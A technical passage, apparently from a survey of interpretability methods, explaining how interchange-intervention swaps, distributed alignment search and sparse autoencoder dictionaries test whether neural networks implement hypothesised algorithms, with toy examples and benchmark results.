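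The part may still be correlated with other variables, as long as later layers don't use that information. This is why swaps are stricter than probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from an activation. Geiger and colleagues compared the two on BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read the logical relation between two phrases, one from each sentence, at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

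The test does not require additive effects. *Causal Abstraction* has a worked example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. These two variables interact as strongly as possible, because changing one always flips the answer, in a direction that depends on the other. A hand-built network for the task still passes every swap. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ swaps for each variable, and another $81^3 = 531{,}441$ in which the two variables come from two different sources.

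### Swaps on a conjunction

The earlier red-square detector, $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot (1,0,1,0) - 1)$, is a simple case of $A$ AND $B$, where $A$ is "red" and $B$ is "square". If we swap the colour, the algorithm predicts 1 when the source is red and the base is square, and 0 otherwise:

| Base (normal output) | Source: blue circle | Source: blue square | Source: red circle | Source: red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
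| Blue circle (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The swap should change the output in only four of the sixteen cases: when a blue square receives red, and when a red square receives blue. In the other twelve, a swap that did nothing at all would pass. We can count how often several wrong alignments would pass:

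| What the swap really moves | Passes, out of 16 | Passes, out of the 4 that should change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16 | 4 |
| Nothing the network uses | 12 | 0 |
| Shape | 10 | 1 |
| Colour and shape together | 12 | 3 |

The last row also describes a layer where the network has already combined the features and kept only whether the object is a red square. Such a layer has no separate colour to move, but the accuracy is still 75%.

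Conjunctions of rare features make the problem worse. If a tenth of objects are red and, independently, a tenth are square, a random swap of colour should change the output only when the base is square and exactly one of the two objects is red. That happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.018$, so a swap that does nothing scores 98.2%.

One remedy is to focus on the swaps that should change the output, which Geiger and colleagues call impactful, but it is better to report the other swaps separately than to drop them. Moving colour and shape together gives the wrong answer in four of the sixteen cases, and in three of those the output should have stayed the same. For example, copying from a red square into a blue circle should leave the output at 0, but moving the whole object makes it 1.

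If we could run only one swap, the best choice would be a blue square as the base and a red circle as the source. Moving the colour turns $(0,1,1,0)$ into $(1,0,1,0)$ and changes the output from 0 to 1, while the output stays at 0 under all three wrong alignments.

Swaps with two sources can find failures that single swaps miss. Suppose a network keeps a backup copy of the object elsewhere, and uses the copy if both the colour and the shape differ from it. A single swap changes only one of them, so all the single swaps pass. But if we start from a blue circle, take red from a red circle and take square from a blue square, the algorithm outputs 1, while the network uses its copy of the blue circle and outputs 0. This network is contrived, but it shows that passing all the single swaps doesn't establish that we can set the features in any combination.

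### Activations that no input produces

A swap combines parts of two runs, and the result may be an activation that the network never produces on its own. Suppose all the objects in the training data are red squares or blue circles. If we copy red into the activation for a blue circle, we get an activation for a red circle, which is not in the data. If the network's output then differs from the algorithm's, the algorithm might still describe how the network handles every object in the data. The outputs can also match only because the strange activation switches on a route through the network that normal inputs don't use.

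The formal definitions deal with part of this. In *Causal Abstraction*, the alignment map for swaps covers only values that some input produces. In the addition network, it covers $h_1 = 18$ but not $h_1 = 17$, because doubling a whole number never gives 17. Lorenz and Tull treat this weaker condition as a separate relation called interchange abstraction. They show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to states in which every swapped part takes its value from a run on some input.

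Each part can come from a different input, though, so interchange abstraction still covers the red circle. No real object is both red and a circle, but "red" can come from one object and "circle" from another.

Leaving out such combinations would often defeat the test, because when red always goes with square, we can't tell from the network's behaviour on real objects whether it uses colour or shape. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, as often as labels based purely on hue did.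 They also prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this uncertainty.

So unusual combinations are necessary, but a failure on one means less than a failure on a combination that is common in the network's data. If all four kinds of object occur in the data, we can check whether a swapped activation resembles the one that a real red circle produces. If it does, the objection is weak. If the data contain no red circles, we can conclude from a failed swap only that the network's separate treatment of colour and shape, if it has one, doesn't extend to new combinations.

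### Choosing pairs that separate the candidates

In the addition example, a badly chosen pair of inputs can fit several algorithms at once. The hidden sum could be $x+y$, $y+z$ or $x+z$. With base $(1,2,3)$ and source $(4,5,6)$, all three predict 12 after the swap. With the same base and source $(4,6,9)$, they predict 13, 16 and 15, so one swap is enough to tell them apart.

Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. It starts with a list of candidate algorithms that all fit the data. At each step it chooses an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, runs it on the real network, and removes the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no allowed intervention up to a set size would distinguish the remaining candidates. On the digit classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

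If the correct algorithm was on the list, every surviving candidate now agrees with the network on all the allowed interventions, including those nobody ran. Otherwise, this agreement isn't guaranteed. In some tests, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then issue a false certificate without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. It therefore seems wise to keep some random interventions even when we have a clever way of choosing them.

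### Sorting inputs by whether the algorithm holds

An accuracy of 0.78 could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, link two inputs if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

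Their simplest test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute $(p \text{ AND } q) \text{ OR } r$, where each statement is true half the time. They began with an algorithm whose only internal variable was the final answer, and found a location in layer 7 where swapping that variable made the model's output match the algorithm's about 78% of the time. Sorting the inputs gave two groups, according to whether $p$ AND $q$ was true. Swaps within each group nearly always matched, but swaps between the groups often failed.

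This is because the location holds only $r$. When $p$ AND $q$ is false in both inputs, the final answer is just $r$, so moving $r$ has the same effect as moving the answer. When $p$ AND $q$ is true in both, the answer is true whatever we move. The swap fails only when the two inputs differ on $p$ AND $q$ and $r$ is false in the source. The inputs differ on $p$ AND $q$ with probability $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$, and $r$ is false in the source with probability $\tfrac12$, so the expected accuracy is $1 - \tfrac{3}{16}$, or 0.81, close to the measured figure.

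The groups also showed what was missing from the algorithm. Li and colleagues added $p$ AND $q$ as a separate variable and found another location where swapping it worked almost perfectly. This is evidence that the model computes $(p \text{ AND } q) \text{ OR } r$ as written, rather than $(p \text{ OR } r) \text{ AND } (q \text{ OR } r)$, which gives the same output on every input but has different intermediate values.

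In a more natural task, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements about who filled what with which drink, then answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm looks up the statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The algorithm worked well for questions about the first three statements or the last, but poorly for questions about the ones in between.

A group with high accuracy can still be uninformative if its swaps aren't expected to change the answer, as with most swaps on a conjunction. Li and colleagues also examined a set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to hold a city's main language. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but some groups reached about 98%. Nearly all of these groups consisted of cities that share one language, English or Spanish. Swapping English for English should change nothing, so these swaps would pass even if the directions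 had no effect on the answer. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions don't represent language in general.

Geiger and colleagues had used a similar search in their BERT study, with 1,000 sentence pairs and a million swaps for each location. They looked for the largest set in which all swaps matched and at least one changed the output. The sets were much larger for BERT, which got 88% of the task right, than for an older kind of network that got 46%. The comparison is encouraging, but requiring only one swap to change the output is a very weak condition for a set that may contain thousands of swaps.

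### How far to trust a measured accuracy

Nobody can run every possible swap on a language model, so a published accuracy is an estimate from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats accuracy as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and attaches a margin of error to the estimate. With a standard bound, estimating accuracy to within 0.02 at 95% confidence takes $\ln(2/0.05)/(2 \times 0.02^2)$, or about 4,600 swaps.

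That bound assumes the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. In practice, people often check the results as they come in and stop once these look good enough, which makes the usual margin too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. The better versions adapt to how much the results vary, and need far fewer swaps when nearly all the results agree. In one case, 64 swaps were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90%, where a simpler method needed 1,141.

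The choice of interventions can affect the result more than sampling error does. Asiaee took a digit classifier with 512 units in one layer and tested whether a version with 256 of them was a good abstraction. Its accuracy was 0.99 when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure accuracy under different interventions, so a paper that gives one number without saying how it chose the swaps leaves out much of the result.

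Asiaee states that a certificate applies only to the estimate and can't show that the algorithm captures how the network works. In the example with rare colours and shapes, a swap that moved nothing would score 98.2% and could easily receive a certificate for 95%. Running more swaps from the same distribution would only narrow the margin around 98.2%.

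## How much a learned alignment proves

To swap a variable, we have to know where the network represents it. In the small networks above, each variable had its own neuron or coordinate. A trained network usually spreads a variable over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. This training uses the results of the swaps, so a high score may come as much from the map's flexibility as from the network's structure.

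### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Feucht and colleagues used in their study of month questions. As Li and colleagues describe it, a swap goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record both activations at the chosen layer and position.
2. Rotate both activations, which rewrites them in new perpendicular axes.
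3. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and run the later layers on it.

If the columns of $R$ are the first $k$ axes, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the new activation is

$$h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b).$$

Suppose two neurons encode colour along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and shape along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A red circle has activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a blue square has activation $(-0.8, 0.6)$. In the rotated axes these become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Copying the first coordinate from the red circle into the blue square gives $(1, 1)$, and rotating back gives $(-0.2, 1.4)$, the activation for a red square. Copying the first neuron's value instead gives $(0.6, 0.6)$, which has a colour of 0.84 and a shape of −0.12. That is close to a red circle, so this swap changes shape as well as colour.

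Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R(y^*_{b,s} \mid b, s),$$

where $y^*_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's output when the variable takes its value from source $s$ and everything else comes from base $b$, and $p_R$ is the network's output probability after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.

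Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, as in the earlier example with shapes. Previous researchers had found no groups of neurons that stood for "this pair matches", but rotating one layer was enough to reveal them.

A rotation also has many free parameters. Choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional activation means setting $k(d-k)$ numbers. For an eight-dimensional subspace of a Gemma 2 2B activation, that is $8 \times 2{,}296 = 18{,}368$. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in training.

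### If the map can be any invertible function

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any invertible function on each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
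2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only interchange interventions.

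The red-square detector illustrates the proof. Suppose some layer has a different activation for each of the four objects. We number the blue circle 1, the red circle 2, the blue square 3 and the red square 4. The map can write an object's number into two coordinates, so a red circle becomes $(2, 2)$ and a blue square becomes $(3, 3)$. We declare that the first coordinate holds the colour.

Copying it from the red circle into the blue square gives $(2, 3)$, which no real object produces. The map must turn this pair back into an activation, but we can choose which one. The algorithm "red and square" predicts 1, so we choose an activation that makes the network output 1. Of the twelve mixed pairs like this, we send three to activations that give 1 and nine to activations that give 0, so every swap matches the algorithm.

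Another algorithm for the same task records whether the object is red and whether it is of a "matching" kind, meaning a red square or a blue circle, and outputs 1 if both are true. Under this algorithm, copying the colour from the red circle into the blue square should give 0, because a blue square is not a matching kind. If we send $(2, 3)$ to an activation that gives 0 and adjust the other mixed pairs, this algorithm also scores 100%. Both algorithms are therefore perfect abstractions of the same network, even though they give different results for the same swap.

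In each case the map computes the answer and supplies the network with an activation that produces it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable. The alignment is supposed to provide that information, but here we invented the alignment.

### Do real networks meet the conditions?

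Text and digital images satisfy condition 1, and a large network has room for most algorithms we would want to test. Condition 3 can fail because some language models can't rank certain tokens first for any activation, but this seems to be rare.

Condition 2 is more demanding. A ReLU can give different inputs the same activation, and a layer that kept only whether an object is a red square would fail the condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet it with probability 1, if we ignore rounding and take the activations at all positions together. In a small trained network, they found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs. But the smallest distance they measured fell from 0.085 between inputs to 0.0003 between activations at the third layer. A map that must distinguish activations this close may exist but be very hard to learn.

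Condition 5 is necessary because the map can't correct the network's mistakes in an ordinary run, where nothing is swapped. Applying the map and then its inverse returns the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change.

Even when all five conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a map exists. The map in the proof is a kind of lookup table, and it may be useless on inputs outside the table. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can find maps like this and whether they work on new inputs.

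### Experiments with more powerful maps

Sutter and colleagues compared three types of map. One left the neurons as they were and searched for the best groups of neurons, one was a rotation or reflection, and one was a RevNet, an invertible neural network that can learn nonlinear functions.

Their most telling test used networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute a logical formula that we can write either as $(p \text{ AND } q) \text{ OR } (q \text{ AND } r)$ or as $q \text{ AND } (p \text{ OR } r)$. They trained one network to use the intermediate values of the first version and another to use those of the second, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The approximate swap accuracies at the second layer were:

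| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p \text{ AND } q) \text{ OR } (q \text{ AND } r)$ | same | 1 | 1 |
| $(p \text{ AND } q) \text{ OR } (q \text{ AND } r)$ | $q \text{ AND } (p \text{ OR } r)$ | 0.75 | 1 |
| $q \text{ AND } (p \text{ OR } r)$ | same | 1 | 1 |
| $q \text{ AND } (p \text{ OR } r)$ | $(p \text{ AND } q) \text{ OR } (q \text{ AND } r)$ | 0.65 | 1 |

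With rotations, we could tell which algorithm each network used. With the RevNet, we could not.

A RevNet can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. On small networks with random weights, it reached over 80% accuracy when the task was to compare two pairs. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. The algorithm's variable records which of the two people is giving, so swapping its value should change the answer to the other name. The RevNet maps reached almost 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the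 model's own.

The theorem does not cover these random models, because they can't do the task. A likely explanation is that the score counts only runs with a swap. When the swap is between two different sentences, the map can produce a new activation that leads to the right name, even if the model only guesses without a swap.

One algorithm for the pairs task stored the first object unchanged, and it scored about 50% with every type of map, which is no better than chance. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm's swaps almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it reached at most 55% even on the training data. So the RevNet was probably too small for the map that exists according to the theorem.

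### Restricting the map

The dilemma in the paper's title is that rotations may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find variables everywhere. Most researchers respond by keeping to linear maps. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But they cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence nonlinearly, with each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude.

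Linear maps are a sensible default, but choosing them rests on an assumption about how networks store information, so a high score can't confirm that assumption. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own task accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can also help solve the task.

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers studying probes proposed measures of complexity, such as the number of bits needed to describe the probe, but never agreed on how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. We can avoid making that choice by reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity. For example, in the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers became sufficient only as training went on, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not have shown. We can also limit the size of a map's outputs.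 *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a map can't amplify a weak signal into a strong one.

### Demanding that the map generalize

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps, and if the class has no limits, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made a similar argument about physical systems and computation decades earlier. Geiger and colleagues reply that a good explanation must do more than describe behaviour we have already seen. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether they match, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

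Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they used different names for training and testing, the RevNet map failed on the random model but remained perfect on the trained one. A rotation also did reasonably well on the trained model. The map for the random model had apparently learned something specific to the names used in training.

Geiger and colleagues also find it reassuring that the maps were hard to learn, even with reversible networks, but this was true mainly for the algorithm that stored the first object. The RevNets in the table above learned the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. Their scores come from inputs that were not in the training data, but those inputs were new random samples of the same kind, which makes the test too easy. The test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in some way that is irrelevant under the algorithm.

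Feucht and colleagues, for example, trained the subspaces for months and sums separately, so the training on months did not reward the plain sums that their swaps between the two tasks produced.

### The subspace illusion

Keeping to linear maps doesn't remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a linear swap can have exactly the predicted effect by a route that the network does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

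$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, which also holds $x$. It does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

With 3 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping $h_3$ gives $(3, 0, 5)$ and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also gives the correct output. The source is 2 higher than the base in $h_1$ and equal to it in $h_2$, so the swap adds 1 to each, giving $(4, 1, 3)$ and an output of $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. This swap uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which is otherwise always zero. Swapping either neuron alone would leave the output unchanged, because $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is zero for both inputs.

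Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Earlier researchers had traced how the model passes on the order of the names, and the MLP in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part. Replacing that MLP's entire hidden activation increased the model's preference for the correct name by 8%. But swapping along a single direction that DAS found in the same activation removed 46.7% of the preference. Taking out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore reduced this effect to 13.5%, although that part had no effect by itself.

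They expect such directions to be common. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later, and a learned direction can use the variation in them. They consider the residual stream safer, and found a direction there whose role they confirmed with other experiments.

### What remains in dispute

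In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the technical definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-neuron network shows why the definition is a problem. Its hidden layer can be rewritten in the perpendicular axes $(1, 1, 0)$, $(1, -1, 2)$ and $(1, -1, -1)$. The output does not depend on the activation along $(1, -1, 2)$, and the activation never varies along $(1, -1, -1)$. The supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)$, now carries the whole signal, while $h_3$ is a mixture of an axis that does not affect the output and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, but argue that it is real in GPT-2,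 where a similar change of axes would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Whether the MLP direction is an illusion therefore depends partly on whether we treat the model's components as real boundaries. Makelov and colleagues offer an equivalent description in which the MLP contains two signals about name order that normally cancel, and the swap moves only one. They find it implausible that so many MLPs would carry such pairs for a reason. Wu and colleagues reject the overall characterisation of the result as an illusion, and a score for the swap alone can't settle the disagreement.

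In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) analyse the cancellation more generally and prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. In the three-neuron network, they add up exactly. With 3 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along $(1, 1, 0)$ raises the output by 2, swapping along $(1, -1, 0)$ lowers it by 2, and swapping $h_3$ raises it by 2. The total is 2, which is also the effect of swapping the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

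The usual DAS loss favours such parts because it keeps falling as the swap makes the target answer more probable. In the small network, the direction with the largest effect is about $(0.44, 0.55, 0.71)$, and a swap along it gives 7.2 where the correct answer is 5. Similarly, in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the model's answer on movie reviews three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximising the effect.

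This result supports Wu and colleagues' view that the training procedure matters, but it doesn't show that a better objective would remove every illusion. Comparing the effects of swapping a learned direction and swapping the whole activation would have raised suspicion about GPT-2's MLP, where only the learned direction worked. But it would have missed $(1, 1, 0)$ in the three-neuron network, because swapping along that direction has the same effect as swapping the whole activation.

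### Learned alignments as evidence for features

Suppose swaps of colour and shape work 95% of the time in some network. If the map is a rotation, this is evidence that later layers respond separately to two linear parts of the activation, at least on the inputs we tested. If only a RevNet reaches 95%, the map may have created the separation itself, as it did with the four numbered objects. A claim that a computation factorizes over learned features should therefore state which maps the search allowed.

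Anyone who reports a learned alignment should also report how well a rival algorithm does with the same maps and data. In the experiment with the logical formulas, an accuracy of 1 with rotations was evidence for the right algorithm because the wrong one scored only 0.65 or 0.75. With the RevNet, both algorithms got the same score, so an accuracy of 1 was no evidence for one over the other.

An SAE's dictionary is a much narrower class of maps than all rotations. Standard training fixes the latents' directions before anyone runs a swap, so the analyst can choose only which latents to move. If swapping a few latents succeeds, the result is therefore harder to attribute to the map's flexibility. A failed swap is more ambiguous, because the network may well represent colour and shape separately along directions that the dictionary doesn't contain.

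## Testing feature dictionaries against known variables

A failed swap is less ambiguous on a task whose variables researchers already know, because we can build a second dictionary directly from those variables. If the second dictionary can change one variable without changing the others, the network represents them separately, and an SAE that can't do the same on the same activations has missed something.

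Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this with GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task where the model has to name the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Ann and Ben. Previous work had found that some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others then copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

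### Building a dictionary from labels

To get a vector for "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the activations $a$ over all prompts with that recipient and subtracted the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

We reconstruct an activation by adding one vector for each of the three attributes to the overall average. To change the recipient, we subtract the old recipient's vector and add the new recipient's vector.

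The same method works for the coloured shapes, whose coordinates stand for red, blue, square and circle. If all four objects are equally common, the overall average is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and the average for red objects is $(1, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting the overall average from the red average gives the vector for red, $(0.5, -0.5, 0, 0)$. The vector for square is $(0, 0, 0.5, -0.5)$. Adding both vectors to the overall average gives $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, a red square.

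This kind of dictionary has no vector for a combination of attributes. Suppose a layer keeps only one number, which is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else. The average is 0.25, and red and square each add 0.25, so the reconstruction of a red square is 0.75. If we edit a blue square to make it red, we get 0.5 instead of 1. So when a dictionary like this works well, that is some evidence that the activation holds the attributes separately.

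### Sufficiency, necessity and control

The sufficiency test replaces activations with their reconstructions. The logit for the right name is normally about 3.3 higher than the logit for the other name, and the score is the share of this difference that remains after the replacement.

The necessity test checks whether the model could do the task without the reconstruction, using only the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out. The test replaces the activation with the overall average plus this error, and compares the result with using the average alone. Suppose the logit difference is 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the error added. The error has then recovered 0.6 of the 3.0 lost by replacing the activation with the average, so the necessity score is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$.

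Unlike those two tests, the control test depends on how the dictionary divides up the activation, because it changes one attribute at a time. Its score, edit accuracy, is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same token as it would with the activation from a prompt where that attribute really is different.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. Makelov and colleagues also split the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Most contributions were close to zero, and the few large ones were the ones expected from the known algorithm. This is direct evidence that the later computation can be described simply in terms of these features.

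SAE latents come without labels, so for each edit a greedy search chooses which latents to remove from the original activation and which to add from the target to bring the original as close to the target as possible. In the main comparison, the search could change only two latents. Its choice can differ from prompt to prompt, so the test doesn't penalize an SAE for having several latents for "Mary" that are active in different contexts.

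But the same freedom would let a composed dictionary pass. To turn a blue square red, the search could remove "blue square" and add "red square", which replaces the whole object. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. If $r$ is the reconstruction without its bias, a latent with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ has weight

$$\frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

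and the weights of all the active latents add up to 1. Removing "blue square" removes a weight of 1, while removing "blue" from a factored dictionary removes only 0.5.

### Task-specific and general SAEs

Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on activations from the task's prompts and others on general web text. The standard SAEs trained on the task passed the sufficiency and necessity tests but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Those trained on general text did poorly on the first two tests and even worse at control.

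In an earlier preprint with the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded that both kinds fell short of supervised dictionaries. The final version is more favourable to SAEs because it adds newer designs. When trained on the task, gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary. They did best when the search could use any active latent, and less well when it had to pick latents whose activity matched the attribute.

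The conditions favored the SAEs, though. The TopK SAEs had three active latents per activation, to match the three attributes, and their training data varied in little besides those attributes. An analyst who wants to discover unknown variables in a general model has neither advantage.

The preprint also reports that SAEs often split a two-valued attribute into many latents with no clear meaning. This splitting could contribute to the poor control, since an edit of two latents can't move a variable that is spread over ten. It can't be the whole explanation, because allowing more changes improved the standard SAEs only slightly.

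### Cause and isolation scores

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether a method can separate facts about the same thing. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of each of its 3,552 cities.

Suppose we think certain latents encode a city's continent. We run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the values of those latents with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. We then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute correctly, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

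With Llama 2 7B, the overall scores were as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Trained on swaps? | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | No | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | No | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | No | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | Yes | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Yes | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both scores | Yes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

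A swap that did nothing would score about 50, because it would leave every other attribute alone but never make the intended change. The SAE scores slightly below that. This may be partly due to its reconstruction error, which Huang and colleagues point out makes the method less faithful to the model. The other methods in the table only select or rotate coordinates, so they don't have this error.

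The SAE's low score may also be due to how they chose the latents. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute and kept the latents it relied on, but a latent can predict an attribute without having much effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when a latent had an effect, linear probes predicted its direction correctly in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the model's own gradients.

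### Why composed latents fail

A better choice of latents would not fix a fully composed dictionary. If the base is a blue square and the source is a red circle, copying only the colour should give a red square. But the "red square" latent is zero in both objects, so no swap can switch it on. Copying only the "red circle" latent leaves "blue square" on, which gives $(1,1,1,1)$. Copying both latents changes the shape too.

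RAVEL is stricter than the control test on names because it uses a fixed set of latents, whereas the search in the control test could take "red square" from the target activation. Penalizing composition this way is reasonable if later layers use colour and shape separately. But if the network responds only to the combination, the composed dictionary may describe the network correctly and still fail RAVEL.

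A variable spread over several latents doesn't have this problem in principle, because the analyst can swap the whole set. But Huang and colleagues found that larger sets generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. If the extra latents also carry other attributes, the analyst must either leave them out and change the variable incompletely, or include them and change the other attributes too.

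### SAE latents against plain neurons

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), offers a fairer comparison. One of its two tracks scores how well a method locates a known variable. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, and the cities from RAVEL. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The score is interchange intervention accuracy for every task except indirect object identification.

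For SAEs, Mueller and colleagues used public ones for Gemma and Llama. They trained a mask to select the latents whose swaps worked best, and trained the same kind of mask on principal components and on plain neurons, by which they mean the coordinates of the activation. All three had the same help in choosing parts, so the comparison is mostly about the parts themselves. DAS had more help, because it could also learn the directions. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over layers:

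| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | Gemma | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer | Llama | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| A city's country | Gemma | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| A city's continent | Llama | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in addition | Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Carried digit in addition | Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

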